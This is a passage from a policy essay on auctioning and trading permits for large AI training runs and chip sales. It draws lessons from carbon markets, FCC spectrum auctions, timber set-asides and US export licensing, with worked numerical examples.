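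| States release permits above | $18.22 (up to 9.0 million) | $19.50 (up to about 11.75 million) |
| States release more above | no second trigger | $29.25 (up to about 11.75 million) |

The low-price reserve began in 2021, and the states have never had to use it.

The European Union's Market Stability Reserve responds to the number of unused permits instead of the price. Each year the European Commission adds up the permits governments have issued since 2008 and subtracts the emissions companies have had to cover, along with a small number of cancelled permits. The result determines how many permits governments sell over the 12 months from September.

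| Unused permits in circulation | What happens |
|---|---|
| More than 1,096 million | 24% of the total goes into the reserve |
| 833 million to 1,096 million | Everything above 833 million goes into the reserve |
| 400 million to 833 million | Nothing |
| Fewer than 400 million | The reserve releases 100 million |

At the end of 2025 there were 1,023.5 million unused permits, so 190.5 million will go into the reserve between September 2026 and August 2027, according to the European Commission's *Publication of the total number of allowances in circulation in 2025* (2026). When there are 1,096 million unused permits, the first two rules withhold almost the same number, about 263 million, so a small change in the count there doesn't cause a large change in supply. But at 400 million, a difference of one permit decides whether 100 million go on sale.

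Counting permits spares officials from choosing a trigger price, but it is slow. The count for December 2025 still affects auctions in August 2027, 20 months later. If the computation in leading training runs keeps growing fivefold a year, it will grow about 15-fold in that time. RGGI's method adjusts supply on the day of the auction, which would suit AI better.

Carbon markets have not clearly settled on either method. RGGI is replacing its low-price reserve with a higher price floor, while Britain is about to do roughly the opposite. Under a deal announced in November 2026 to link its carbon market with the EU's, Britain will drop its auction reserve price and set up its own stability reserve, initially holding 29.5 million permits, according to the National Law Review's *UK and EU Conclude Negotiations on Linking Their Emissions Trading Systems*. But Britain is doing this to fit in with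 the EU, so the change is little evidence of which method works better.

### Holding back 15 permits out of 100

Suppose an AI regulator caps permits at 100, offers 85 and holds back 15. It will release some of the 15 if the price would otherwise exceed $8 million. Developers want five fewer permits for every $1 million increase in price.

| | Low demand | Middling demand | High demand |
|---|---|---|---|
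| Permits wanted if they were free | 110 | 135 | 160 |
| Price for 85 permits | $5 million | $10 million | $15 million |
| Permits released | 0 | 10 | 15 |
| Final price | $5 million | $8 million | $12 million |
| Price if the regulator had sold all 100 at once | $2 million | $7 million | $12 million |

If demand is moderate, the regulator releases 10 permits and holds the price at $8 million. If demand is high, it runs out of permits and the price rises well above the trigger.

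Because the 15 reserve permits are part of the cap, the reserve never makes permits cheaper than selling all 100 at once would. It raises the price when demand is low or middling and has no effect when demand is high. RGGI's high-price reserve is on top of its cap, so it can lower the price below what the cap alone would produce, but it also allows more emissions. According to the Connecticut page, RGGI's cap is due to fall by 90% between 2026 and 2037, but by only 61% if the states release every reserve permit. *Updated RGGI Third Program Review Demand Supply Outlook* (2026), from the market-data company cCarbon, forecasts that the states will draw on both levels of the reserve every year from 2027. A reserve used every year in effect raises the cap. An AI regulator that has set its cap at the most training it considers safe shouldn't add a reserve on top of it.

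Holding permits back can also raise revenue. With low demand, the regulator in the example collects $425 million from 85 permits, compared with $200 million from all 100, so a finance ministry might favour the reserve for its revenue, which is the wrong reason. A government that needs a fixed sum has the opposite incentive, to sell more permits when the price is low. The EU recently sold extra carbon permits until they had raised €8 billion, which took about 111 million permits, as S&P Global reported. The average price was roughly €72. At €50, the EU would have had to sell 160 million, adding to supply when demand was weak.

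A more serious objection to releasing AI permits when the price is high is that a discovery that makes them more valuable could also make each run more dangerous. In a carbon market, a high price usually means that cutting emissions is harder than expected, and a tonne of carbon dioxide does no more damage than before. With AI, an automatic release might allow more training just when runs have become riskier. A regulator could instead treat the trigger price as a reason to review the cap, and release permits only if evaluators find that the risk hasn't risen.

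### Pressure to release

Withheld permits affect today's price only if buyers believe the regulator will keep them off the market. Suppose a training run is worth $12 million to a developer, after computing costs, if it starts now, and $11 million if it starts in six months. If the developer is sure permits will cost at least $12 million in six months, it will bid up to $12 million today. If it thinks there is a 50% chance that officials will give in and sell the withheld permits for $6 million, waiting is worth $2.5 million on average, so it will bid no more than $9.5 million today, and the price falls even though the regulator has released no permits.

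The effect depends on how much value a run loses if it is delayed. If the run would be worth only $6 million in six months, the developer gains nothing by waiting and still bids up to $12 million. A frontier developer racing its rivals may be in that position, but a company training a specialised model for its own use could probably wait.

In March 2026 the RGGI states released all 7.85 million permits then in the high-price reserve. In late April they announced that Virginia would rejoin on July 1, six months earlier than most traders expected, and its power plants looked likely to need more permits than the state would bring with it. By May 4 the price of a permit for December delivery had reached $55.65, up from $25.85 at the start of 2025, according to Xpansiv's *Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative (RGGI) Quarterly Market Report* (2026). Four days later, in a short statement titled *RGGI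 States Monitoring the Market* (2026), the states noted that about 60 million surplus permits were in circulation and hinted that lasting high prices might lead to changes in the programme. The price fell by a third, to $37, before the states had sold any extra permits.

Traders then decided that the states had few ways to lower prices that year, and the price climbed back to about $45. They were partly wrong. The states added about 3.5 million permits from their set-aside accounts to the September auction and 2.2 million to December's, according to Caiazza, in *RGGI Is Running Out of Gas*. The states had kept these permits for other purposes, so a government worried about prices may sell permits it has set aside. The extra supply didn't bring prices down for long. The September auction ended at $37.65, and in mid-November permits for later delivery were trading above $47.

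Buyers also seem to have considered future supply. In early July, permits for December 2027 cost about $3 less than permits for December 2026. Xpansiv thinks traders expected a shortage at the end of 2026, when a three-year compliance period closes. The larger reserves due in 2027 may also have lowered the later price, but nobody can tell from these prices alone how much each factor mattered.

A promise to destroy permits can be just as easy to break. Since 2023 the EU has cancelled any permits in its reserve above 400 million, and by the end of 2024 it had cancelled 3.2 billion, according to The Brussels Times' *EU carbon market reform seeks to end invalidation of surplus emissions permits*. In April 2026 the Commission proposed ending the cancellations. If the EU keeps the permits, it could sell them later, so power companies have to guess whether it will when they decide what to pay for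 a permit today.

An AI regulator would face similar pressure, because developers would point to idle permits and politicians would worry about falling behind China. A law could require the regulator to cancel unreleased permits at the end of each year, which would at least stop a large stock from building up. It could also require published evidence on safety before any early release, and give the decision to a body that doesn't receive the revenue. The legislature could still change these rules, but complete commitment would be a mistake anyway, because evidence about the danger of large models will change and the regulator should be free to act on it. The rules need to prevent the regulator from releasing permits merely because buyers are complaining about the price.

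### Saving permits for later

RGGI permits never expire, so a power company can buy more than it needs when prices are low and use the rest when they are high. This smooths prices, but it can also leave a large stock of old permits that weakens later caps. In response, the states have issued fewer new permits, cutting their caps by a total of 139.5 million between 2014 and 2020 and by another 86.8 million between 2021 and 2025, according to RGGI, Inc.

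It is also hard to tell how many saved permits are spare. Xpansiv put the surplus for the end of 2026 at about 44 million, compared with the states' May estimate of around 60 million permits then in circulation. It then subtracted 13 million that companies would probably keep as a safety margin. Power companies had already earmarked some of the remaining 31 million for 2027. A regulator that counts every unused permit as available supply will underestimate how tight the market is.

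Saving permits makes much less sense for AI than for carbon emissions. Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for so long that it matters little whether a power plant emits a tonne this year or next, but the timing of training runs could matter a great deal. If developers get 100 permits a year and save 30 in each of the first two years, they can use 160 in the third, and evaluators who planned for 100 would have to handle 160.

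A saved permit also allows a more capable model as training methods improve. To offset a year of progress at the rate given earlier, the regulator would have to cut a permit for 10²⁵ FLOP to about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, though letting permits expire would be simpler.

But expiry creates two problems. A developer whose chips arrive two months late could lose its permit, and one with spare permits in December might start a run of little value just to use them up. A short extension for runs already scheduled would solve most of the first problem. Resale would help with the second, because the developer could sell its spare permits to someone with a better use for them.

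### Speculators and hoarders

Resale lets companies sell permits when their plans change, and it gives those that missed the auction a second chance to buy. It also attracts investors. Anyone may bid in a RGGI auction, whether or not they have ever owned a power plant, and Caiazza reports in *The RGGI Dilemma* that investors bought between 43% and 53% of the permits in each of six recent auctions. Caiazza, a long-standing critic of the programme, objects that when an investor buys a permit for $20 and resells it for $40, the extra $20 goes to the investor rather than to the states, which could have spent it on cutting electricity bills.

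That is true, but the investor would also have taken the loss if the price had fallen. The figures don't show that investors caused the high prices of 2026. Permits held for investment fell from about 60 million to 37 million in the year to June, which suggests that investors were selling while prices rose. Without those sales, prices might have gone higher. RGGI, Inc. reported that the independent monitor that reviewed the June auction found no material evidence of collusion or manipulation among the 55 bidders.

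Hoarding by a competitor is more worrying than speculation, because a speculator eventually wants to sell. Suppose a permit for a training run costs $50 million, and a rival's new model would reduce an established developer's profits by $80 million. If only one permit is left, the established developer gains $30 million by buying it and leaving it unused. If three are left, it would have to buy all of them for at least $150 million, which is more than the profits it would protect. Hoarding is therefore most tempting when permits are few and large.

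There is some precedent in American aviation, where airlines need slots to land at the busiest airports. Schwartz notes that new airlines have accused large ones of colluding to hoard these slots. An airline has little reason to sell a slot to a rival that will use it to take customers away. In 2011, the Federal Aviation Administration let Delta and US Airways swap slots on the condition that some were auctioned to small and new airlines.

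In RGGI auctions, no bidder may bid for more than 25% of the permits, and companies with ownership ties share one limit. In an example from RGGI, Inc., one parent company owns 63% of a bidder through a subsidiary and 30% of another bidder directly, so the two bidders have to divide 25% between them. If a bidder has agreed to buy permits from another bidder after the auction, those count against its limit too. For AI, such a rule would have to cover cloud providers that own stakes in the laboratories that rent their chips, and perhaps long-term supply contracts, which can tie two companies together without shared ownership.

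The same 25% limit would work badly in a small AI auction. In the earlier sale of four permits, developers A and B would each win two, at $50 million per permit. A 25% limit would allow each developer only one, so A, B, C and D would all get a permit. There would be no losing bid to set the price, so without a reserve price they would all pay nothing. The permits' total value to their holders would also fall from $320 million to $260 million. A 50% limit would leave the original result unchanged and still prevent A from buying all four. RGGI can use a tighter limit because it has dozens of bidders.

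To stop a company from stockpiling permits, a regulator needs to limit total holdings. A limit on purchases alone still lets the company build up a large stock over several auctions or buy permits from others afterwards. The regulator could also cancel or resell any permit that the holder hasn't used within, say, six months. Airlines subject to a similar rule have sometimes flown nearly empty planes to keep their slots. A company could run pointless training to keep its permits, but this would cost much more.

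### Reselling a licence after a safety check

Resale is much harder to justify when the government granted a licence because of who the applicant was. In the earlier example with three developers, B wins the licence if A fails the safety test because of poor security. If resale were unrestricted, A would buy the licence from B within days, undoing the test. B would accept anything above $95 million and A would pay up to $105 million, so a sale at $100 million would leave each $5 million better off. But C's expected losses would rise from $5 million to $35 million, and the three developers' combined gain would fall from $50 million to $30 million.

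The simplest solution is for the government to grant safety approval separately from the right to use a certain amount of computation. The approval would apply to one developer and one set of plans, and nobody could sell it. The right to use computation would be a permit that its holder could sell to any other approved developer. Christoph's risk multiplier would fit this arrangement well, because a sale to a riskier developer would automatically reduce the amount of training the permits allow. In the earlier illustration, eight permits allow a developer with a multiplier of 0.8 to carry out a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. If it sells them to a developer with a multiplier of 1.5, they allow only about 5.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

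Resale works only if the buyer already has an approval or a rating. A regulator that can examine six developers a year needs about two months for each, and a permit might expire before the regulator finishes examining a new buyer. Approving developers in advance would avoid the delay, but there may be only five to ten of them, all competitors, and one with a spare permit might rather leave it unused than sell it to another. The regulator could offer to take permits back for most of the original price and auction them again, which would give holders a reason to return them without dealing with a rival. Partial refunds would also leave little opportunity to profit from speculation.

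Companies could still get around a ban on selling approvals. One company could buy another that holds an approval, pay it to train a model to order, or buy the finished weights. A takeover should therefore trigger a new safety check, as should any transfer of the weights to a company that hasn't passed one. Otherwise a developer with poor security could obtain a dangerous model without holding a licence to train it.

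## Whether high prices shut out smaller developers

A developer that misses an auction can buy a permit from another holder, but only if it can afford the price. A common objection to selling permits is that small companies can't afford them. This objection rests on the assumptions that small developers need permits, that the price burdens them more than it burdens large companies, that they can't borrow to pay it, and that established companies will outbid them to keep them out. How far each assumption holds depends mostly on what the permit covers and how the regulator charges for it.

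The cap excludes some developers whatever the price. If 25 developers each want one of 20 licences, five go without whether a licence costs $50 million or nothing, though the price affects which five. Giving licences away might not change who ends up using them if holders can resell them, because a small developer whose run is worth $30 million would do better to sell its licence for $50 million than to use it. That developer would forgo the run but be $50 million richer.

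### Who would need a permit

A licence for very large training runs wouldn't affect most small developers. Under the earlier assumptions, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $140 million, so a company with $5 million to spend on training could afford only about 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

However, a fixed threshold would affect smaller companies over time. On the trends given earlier, each FLOP gets about 30% cheaper a year. If that continues, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP will cost about $98 million in a year and $48 million in three, which many more start-ups could afford. The regulator could raise the threshold to spare them, but the same computation also produces more capable models each year.

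Small companies could also need licences if the rule counts the computation used to train a model they download and adapt. A company might spend $100,000 fine-tuning a model that cost another developer $140 million to train. An exemption for small modifications, like the one in California's vetoed bill, would solve this.

Chip permits are different because almost every developer buys or rents accelerators. Suppose a permit costs $3,400 per H100-equivalent, a tenth of the H100's price at its release and the top of the range that Plan A seemed to imply. A company that buys 64 H100s pays $218,000 for permits on top of $2.2 million for the chips. A company that rents pays through the hourly rate. If the permit's price is spread over 3.9 years of continuous use, it adds about 10 cents, or 5%, to an hourly rate of $2.

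Rents would probably rise on older chips too, since developers who rent chips don't care when the owner bought them. A cloud company that already had a million H100-equivalents could then earn almost $900 million more a year without buying any permits. Exempting each buyer's first thousand chips would help small companies that own their hardware, but not the many that rent it.

### Flat fees and charges per unit

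Suppose one developer plans a training run with $20 million of computing and another plans one with $1 billion. How much a licence fee affects each developer depends heavily on how the regulator calculates the fee.

| | $20 million run | $1 billion run |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 7.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Flat fee of $10 million | adds 50% | adds 1% |
| $1 million per 10²⁵ FLOP | adds 7% ($1.4 million) | adds 7% ($71 million) |

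The flat fee raises $20 million from the two developers together. A charge of about $275,000 per 10²⁵ FLOP would raise the same amount, and the smaller developer would pay less than $400,000 of it.

An auction of run licences works like a flat fee, because the winners pay the same price whatever the size of their runs. In the earlier sale of four permits at $50 million each, a developer planning a $20 million run would have paid two and a half times as much for its permit as for computing. Christoph's permits, which cover amounts of computation, avoid this problem if the units are small. If each permit covers 10²⁵ FLOP and the holder can't split it, a run of 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP needs two permits.

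Even a proportional charge can drive out a developer with a thin profit margin. If the $20 million run would bring in $21 million, a 7% charge turns a $1 million profit into a loss of about $400,000. If the $1 billion run would bring in $1.3 billion, the charge cuts the profit from $300 million to about $230 million, and the run still goes ahead. Small companies probably have thinner margins while they are looking for customers, but the charge would shut them out because of those margins more than their size.

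A fee that starts at a threshold gives developers a reason to stop just below it. Suppose a flat fee of $10 million applies only above 10²⁶ FLOP, and each extra dollar of computing earns a developer $1.25. The developer makes 25 cents on each extra dollar, so it must spend at least $40 million beyond the threshold to recover the fee. Developers that would otherwise have spent between $140 million, the cost of 10²⁶ FLOP, and $180 million will stop at the threshold. With a $50 million fee, so will developers that would have spent up to $340 million, enough for about 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

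A charge per unit causes the same jump if a developer that crosses the threshold owes it on the whole run. At $1 million per 10²⁵ FLOP, the bill goes from nothing to $10 million at the threshold. Charging only for the computation above the threshold is better. A run of 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP then costs an extra $1 million, and no developer in the example has a reason to stop early.

A regulator may welcome developers stopping at the threshold if the danger begins there. But a flat fee mainly deters companies that would have gone slightly over it, many of which are trying to catch up, and barely affects the leaders.

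### Raising the money

Suppose two developers each plan a training run that costs $100 million in computing and will earn $200 million in two years. A large company that can raise money at 6% a year values that income at $178 million today, so it will pay up to $78 million for a licence. A start-up whose investors demand 25% a year values the income at $128 million, so it will pay at most $28 million.

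This is unfair to the start-up only if its investors are too pessimistic. If the start-up really has a 28% chance of earning nothing, 25% is about the right rate, and the large company is the better choice.

Investors seem hesitant to back newcomers. *The Case for Affirmative Action* (Ayres and Cramton, 1995) describes an American auction of paging licences in which capital markets were reluctant to finance companies without much experience in the business. When Congress authorised spectrum auctions in 1993, legislators feared that the auctions would exclude small businesses and rural telephone companies that lacked access to capital, according to a Congressional Budget Office memorandum, *Impending Defaults by Winning Bidders in the FCC's C Block Auction* (Moore, 1997).

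A small company can sometimes pay high licence prices by finding a rich backer. NextWave, the largest winner in an auction reserved for small businesses, had money from Qualcomm and Sony. AI start-ups could turn to the big cloud companies, but some of those are the competitors that newcomers are supposed to challenge.

### Paying to keep a rival out

Even a well-funded newcomer may lose to an established company that wants to protect its profits. The economists Richard Gilbert and David Newbery made this argument about patents in 1982, and it applies equally to licences. Suppose a company with no competitors earns $100 million, but if a newcomer wins the licence, each will earn $35 million. The established company would lose $65 million, so it will bid up to that amount, while the newcomer will bid no more than $35 million. In an auction where the price rises until one of them drops out,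 the established company wins for about $35 million and keeps the other $65 million of its profit.

The incumbent doesn't need to use what it buys. Tauman, Weiss and Zhao (2017) note that in Gilbert and Newbery's account a monopolist may acquire patents that it neither uses nor licenses.

Cramton, Kwerel and colleagues (2011), in *Using Spectrum Auctions to Enhance Competition in Wireless Services*, give a version for an incumbent that already holds M licences. The most it will pay for another is

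(M + 1) × profit per licence without a rival − M × profit per licence with one

If each licence earns $50 million without a rival and $35 million with one, an incumbent that already holds three licences will bid up to $95 million for a fourth, while a newcomer will bid no more than $35 million. If taking part costs even a little, newcomers who expect to lose will stay away, and the incumbent can get the licence for the reserve price.

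Pre-emption works because competition lowers the companies' combined profits, from $100 million to $70 million in the first example. If the newcomer would mostly serve different customers, the two might earn $60 million each. The incumbent would then bid only $40 million, and the newcomer would win. If the new model were so good that whoever trained it would take the whole market, both companies would bid up to $100 million, and the incumbent would have no advantage.

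As Salant (1982) pointed out in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, the argument also assumes that the winner can't sell the licence afterwards. Suppose a newcomer that wins can sell to the incumbent for $50 million. Both will then bid up to $50 million, and either might win, but the incumbent ends up with the licence either way. A limit on how many licences one company may hold would do more for competition.

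Reinganum (1984), in *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly*, found that when innovation is uncertain, an incumbent invests less in it than a challenger does. The incumbent is still earning its old profits, so it has less to gain from hurrying. This is encouraging for competition once both companies have licences, but it doesn't help the newcomer get one. If a run has only a 50% chance of producing a competitive model, the incumbent still outbids the newcomer because both companies' highest bids halve, the incumbent's from $65 million to $32.5 million and the newcomer's from $35 million to $17.5 million.

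Buying licences just to keep a newcomer out is harder in frontier AI because there are several established developers. Suppose a newcomer would earn $35 million and cost each of five established developers $10 million. Together the five would lose $50 million, but none would pay more than $10 million just to block the newcomer.

Cramton and colleagues are less optimistic, because the incumbents in their model would also use the licence. Suppose a licence earns $30 million when four companies compete and $25 million when five do. The newcomer drops out at $25 million, and the four incumbents bid one another up to $30 million. The model would fit AI if an established developer could make as good use of its next training run as a newcomer could of its first, which seems plausible for a company with a large staff and millions of customers.

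### When computing already costs too much

Licence fees would matter less if the price of chips already shut out small companies. Bornstein and Bedi, who hope that trading allowances would reward small companies for efficiency, estimate that a company with OpenAI's traffic needs at least 120,000 H100s to answer its users, at a cost of $3.6 billion. That looks too high. At 2.5 billion prompts a day, with chips running at 40% of their peak speed, about 59,000 would be enough on average, for roughly $1.8 billion. A newcomer would need fewer still, because it doesn't start with OpenAI's traffic.

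Tom Stroup, a former head of an industry association, made much the same argument about small bidders in an American spectrum auction. He said in RCR Wireless News' *Small companies feel pinch in big auction* that they had a point but were being a little unrealistic, because a small company could not afford to build and run a wireless network.

A licence fee makes little difference to the smallest developers, since a company with $50 million can't afford a $140 million run even if the licence is free. But a $50 million licence rules out every medium-sized developer with between $140 million and $190 million to spend, and these are the newcomers most likely to compete with the leaders.

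A government offering help therefore needs to decide whether it is meant for small companies or for new competitors. Cramton and colleagues give the example of MCI, a large American telephone company that considered bidding for mobile licences in the 1990s. It would have been a new competitor but not a small company. Similarly, a carmaker that starts training frontier models might increase competition more than a tiny start-up would, but it would get nothing from a programme for small businesses.

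### Set-asides and discounts for timber

The US Forest Service has long reserved some timber sales for companies with no more than 500 employees. Athey, Coey and Levin (2013), in *Set-Asides and Subsidies in Auctions*, compared these set-asides with letting everyone bid and giving small companies a discount. They studied 1,330 sales in California between 1982 and 1989, of which 163 were set-asides. Using only the unrestricted sales, they estimated what timber was worth to each kind of company and what it cost to enter an auction. They then used a model built from these estimates to predict prices in the set-aside sales, and the average prediction was within 2% of the actual average.

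Reserving a timber sale for small companies reduced its efficiency, meaning the value the timber created after the cost of bidding, by 17%. Revenue fell by only about 5%. The average reserved sale lost 1.7 large bidders but gained 2.1 small ones, who presumably expected a better chance of winning. Without these extra small bidders, revenue would have fallen by 30%.

With a 6% subsidy in every sale, small companies would have bought as much timber as they did under the set-asides, while prices would have been 4% higher and efficiency 2% higher. A small company that wins with a bid of $106 pays $100. If a tract is worth $100 to a large company and $80 to a small one, the subsidy lets the small company bid up to $84.80. The large company still wins, but pays $84.80 instead of $80. If the tract is worth $97 to the small company, it can bid up to $102.82, so it wins and pays $94.34. The government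 receives $2.66 less than the $97 the large company would have paid without the subsidy, and the tract goes to a company that values it $3 less. In the timber sales, the gains from tougher competition would have outweighed such losses.

Set-asides did much better when Athey and colleagues used their model to choose which sales to reserve. The best selection was almost as efficient as the subsidy. Reserving the smallest sales did worse than the real programme.

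Copying the 6% figure for AI would be a mistake. Timber was usually worth much more to the large companies, but small ones still won about half of the unrestricted sales, so a small subsidy was enough to match the set-asides. Newcomers to frontier AI might win nothing without a much bigger subsidy. If a licence is worth $100 million to a leading developer and $50 million to a newcomer, the newcomer would need to pay half price to compete. A subsidy also doesn't guarantee that any small company wins. Results average out over more than a thousand timber sales, but Athey and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee may matter more in a one-off sale such as a spectrum auction. Results wouldn't average out in an auction of four training licences either.

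### Discounts for spectrum

In autumn 1994 the FCC gave women and minority bidders a 40% discount on certain paging licences and let them pay over ten years, so in effect they paid half price. Ayres and Cramton argue that this increased the government's revenue. In their example, four bidders compete for two licences and each wants one. Two strong bidders would pay up to $100 million and two weak ones up to $50 million. In an open auction the strong bidders win for about $50 million each, so the government gets $100 million. If it reserves one licence for the weak bidders, they bid its price up to $50 million while the strong bidders push the price of the other to $100 million, and total revenue rises to $150 million.

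The example depends on there being only as many strong bidders as licences. With a third strong bidder, the open auction would raise $200 million, and the set-aside would cost the government $50 million.

In the real auction, PageMart was about to win five licences for $76 million when a minority-controlled company bid against it, and PageMart ended up paying $93 million. Favoured bidders won 11 of the 30 licences. Ayres and Cramton estimated that the government gained $15 million overall, by comparing the auction with one held that summer with smaller preferences. Prices could have changed between the two for other reasons. Their later article, *Deficit Reduction Through Diversity*, gives a figure of $45 million.

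Discounts can also counter pre-emptive bidding if they are large enough. In the earlier example, the incumbent will pay up to $65 million and the newcomer up to $35 million. A 25% discount lets the newcomer bid up to $46.7 million. It still loses, but the government's revenue rises because the incumbent has to pay $46.7 million instead of $35 million. For the newcomer to win, the discount has to exceed 46%. With a 50% discount it can bid up to $70 million, so it wins at $65 million and pays $32.5 million. The government then receives $2.5 million less than it would without a discount.

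In *Small Bidders in License Auctions for Wireless Personal Communications Services*, a study for the Congressional Budget Office, Musick (2005) found that discounts for small bidders had a small effect in two mobile auctions. Small bidders rarely used them to beat larger competitors, and the discounts reduced revenue by a little over 2%. Set-asides had cost more in an earlier auction, where small companies paid 31% to 61% less for reserved licences than others paid for comparable ones.

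Discounts for small companies give large companies a reason to bid through them. In the example with the 25% discount, the incumbent could set up a small company to bid, win at $46.7 million and pay only $35 million. This would cancel the extra revenue and leave the market as concentrated as before.

The FCC had trouble with this kind of arrangement in an auction that ended in January 2015. Discounts reduced the amount the government was due to collect by $3.6 billion, from about $45 billion to $41.3 billion, according to *Ugly is Only Skin Deep* (Ford and Stern, 2015). Much of the controversy concerned the satellite company Dish, which had bid in partnership with two small companies, according to the Washington think tank ITIF (2015). The FCC later refused the two partners their discounts because Dish had too much control over them, and they gave up some of their licences. The FCC sold those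 licences again in June 2026.

Despite this, the FCC has kept the discounts. For the 2026 sale it adopted new revenue limits for small businesses in *Enhancing National Security Through the Auction of AWS-3 Spectrum Licenses* (2025). An AI regulator could limit abuse by capping the total discount in dollars and by treating a small company and its large investor as one bidder. It should also reclaim the discount if the permit passes to a large company. The FCC does this for mobile licences, but the amount it reclaims shrinks over five years. An AI permit might last only a few months, so the regulator could reclaim the full discount.

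Discounts should also apply only to developers that have passed the safety test. A developer's small size isn't evidence that it is careful, and a start-up may have less to spend on security than the companies it is trying to catch up with.

### Buying licences on credit

The FCC's most generous help for small bidders ended badly. In 1995 and 1996 it auctioned 493 mobile licences, known as the C block, only to companies with annual revenue below $125 million and assets below $500 million. Small businesses got a 25% discount. Winners paid 10% of the price at the start and the rest over ten years, at the government's own low borrowing rate. For the first six years they owed only interest.

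Bids reached $10.2 billion, or about $45 for each person in the areas covered, compared with $15 in a sale to large companies a year earlier. Moore calculates that cheap credit reduced the real cost to about $25, still far more than the large companies had paid. The winners then needed another $4 billion to $6 billion to pay their debts and build networks, but investors wouldn't supply it. The second-largest winner, Pocket Communications, went bankrupt in March 1997, and the FCC suspended everyone's payments.

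The three largest winners went bankrupt, and a fourth had failed to make its down payment. Together they had made about 75% of the winning bids by value, according to Cramton and colleagues. The FCC tried to take back NextWave's licences and lost in the Supreme Court in 2003. NextWave later returned most of them in a settlement and sold the rest to Verizon for $3 billion. Some of the spectrum went unused for almost a decade. Musick cites estimates that consumers lost nearly $40 billion.

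Instalments encourage high bids because a buyer can default if the licence turns out to be worth little. Suppose a licence will be worth either $100 million or $20 million, with equal probability. A company that has to pay in full will bid up to the average, $60 million. A company that pays 10% now and the rest once it knows the value can bid up to about $91 million. If the licence is worth $100 million, it pays the remaining $82 million and makes $9 million overall. If the licence is worth $20 million, it defaults and loses its $9 million deposit. It breaks even on average, and the government bears the rest of the loss. The company with the least to lose from bankruptcy is likely to win such an auction.

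Some C-block winners blamed their difficulties on a fall in telecoms share prices and regulatory delays, though other companies disputed this. Experience after the FCC abolished instalments suggests that instalments were at least part of the problem. In a 1999 sale of returned licences, the FCC kept the set-asides and discounts but required full payment, and by 2004 none of the small winners had defaulted. The FCC had also divided many licences into smaller ones that cost less, so the end of instalments may not be the only reason.

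Even these licences often didn't stay with small companies. By late 2004, larger businesses held more than 40% of the coverage that small bidders had won in the 1999 sale. Paying in full prevented the defaults but didn't stop the takeovers, so it wasn't enough if the aim was to create lasting small competitors.

Credit would be riskier for AI permits than for spectrum licences. The government can at least try to reclaim a radio licence if the buyer defaults, but a developer that has finished its training run can default on the fee and keep the model. A regulator could instead collect payment in stages, each just before the developer uses the computation it covers. At $5 million per 10²⁵ FLOP, permits for a three-month run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost just under $4 million a week. With the metered chips that Petrie proposed, the regulator could load each week's hours onto the chips after receiving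 payment. A small developer would still have to pay $50 million in total, but it wouldn't need all of it months before the run began.

### Subsidising the computing

For most developers, computing costs much more than a permit would, so a government could help them more by lowering the cost of computing than by lowering the price of permits. On the $20 million run, the charge of $1 million per 10²⁵ FLOP came to $1.4 million. A 10% subsidy for computing would more than cover that.

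Davies and Vipra (2025), in *Computing Commons*, a study for the Ada Lovelace Institute, describe several ways governments can provide computing power. They can run their own machines, for science in general or specifically for AI; support a network of smaller data centres; or give users vouchers for commercial services. Davies and Vipra find that most existing programmes mainly serve researchers, and warn that vouchers may simply subsidise the big cloud companies.

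India subsidises access to chips that belong to private providers. In 2025 the Indian government said it had about 38,000 chips available at an average of 65 rupees (roughly 75 cents) an hour. That is well below the $2 assumed here for an H100, but some of the chips were less powerful than H100s, so the prices aren't fully comparable. The start-up Sarvam AI obtained 4,096 H100s for six months. If it used them all for a single run, they could perform about 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the EU's threshold but only a quarter of 10²⁶.

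In 2025 Canada announced a fund of up to C$300 million to pay part of small and medium-sized companies' computing bills. It also wants more computing capacity at home, and in early 2026 the Government of Canada's *Enabling large-scale sovereign AI data centres* invited proposals for sites of more than 100 megawatts that would serve a broad range of Canadian customers. The EU gives start-ups free time on some of its public supercomputers.

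Vouchers would work poorly under a cap on chips, because they increase demand without increasing supply. Suppose a country has 100 million chip-hours to rent out. At $2 an hour, small developers use 20 million and large ones 80 million. For every 10 cents the price rises, small developers want 1 million fewer hours and large ones 2 million fewer. The government then gives small developers a voucher worth 60 cents an hour.

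| | Without vouchers | With vouchers |
|---|---|---|
| Market price per hour | $2.00 | $2.20 |
| Small developers pay | $2.00 | $1.60 |
| Hours for small developers | 20 million | 24 million |
| Hours for large developers | 80 million | 76 million |
| Income of chip owners | $200 million | $220 million |

The vouchers give small developers a fifth more computing and cost the government $14.4 million. Chip owners receive an extra $20 million, more than the vouchers cost, because large developers also pay more.

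If the government bought chips and reserved them for small developers, everyone else would still have less computing, and prices outside the scheme would rise. But the government would own the reserved machines, so it wouldn't have to pay higher rent for them. It would also know in advance how much computing small developers would get.

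## Who collects the scarcity value: US licences for chip sales to China

In the voucher example, a limit on chips let their owners collect more than the government spent. Auctioning permits should bring such gains to the government instead. But a permit has value only if the chip sells for less than buyers would pay, and a chipmaker with little competition can raise its price. The closest real case is the American licensing of Nvidia's H200 for sale to China, although the US government charged a fixed percentage rather than holding an auction.

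### One seller and a quota

Suppose the demand for chips is

P = 100 − Q

where Q is the number of chips on sale and P is the price, in dollars, at which buyers will take them all. The chips cost nothing to make. The government allows only 30 sales and auctions 30 licences, each good for one chip. Buyers will pay up to $70 for the 30th chip, including the licence.

If many sellers compete, they undercut one another until the chip is free. A licence then sells for $70 and the government collects $2,100.

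A single seller would charge $50 without a quota and sell 50 chips. If it kept that price under the 30-chip quota, licences would sell for $20. But it can raise its price to $70 and still sell all 30 chips. Nobody will then pay for a licence, so the government gets nothing and the seller takes all $2,100. Holding the auction before the seller names its price doesn't change this, because bidders will expect $70.

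Krishna (1990), in *The Case of the Vanishing Revenues*, proved that licence sales raise no revenue if a monopolist can set a separate price for the market with the quota. Even when buyers can trade between markets, the sales raise no revenue unless the quota is well below what buyers would have bought without it.

The government can recover part of the money by setting a minimum price, or reserve, for the licence or by taxing the sale. With a reserve of $40 per chip, the seller earns the most, $900, by charging another $30. If it charged $35, buyers would pay $75 per chip and take only 25 chips, so the seller would earn $875.

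| | Competing sellers, auction | One seller, auction | One seller, auction with a $40 reserve | One seller, 25% tax |
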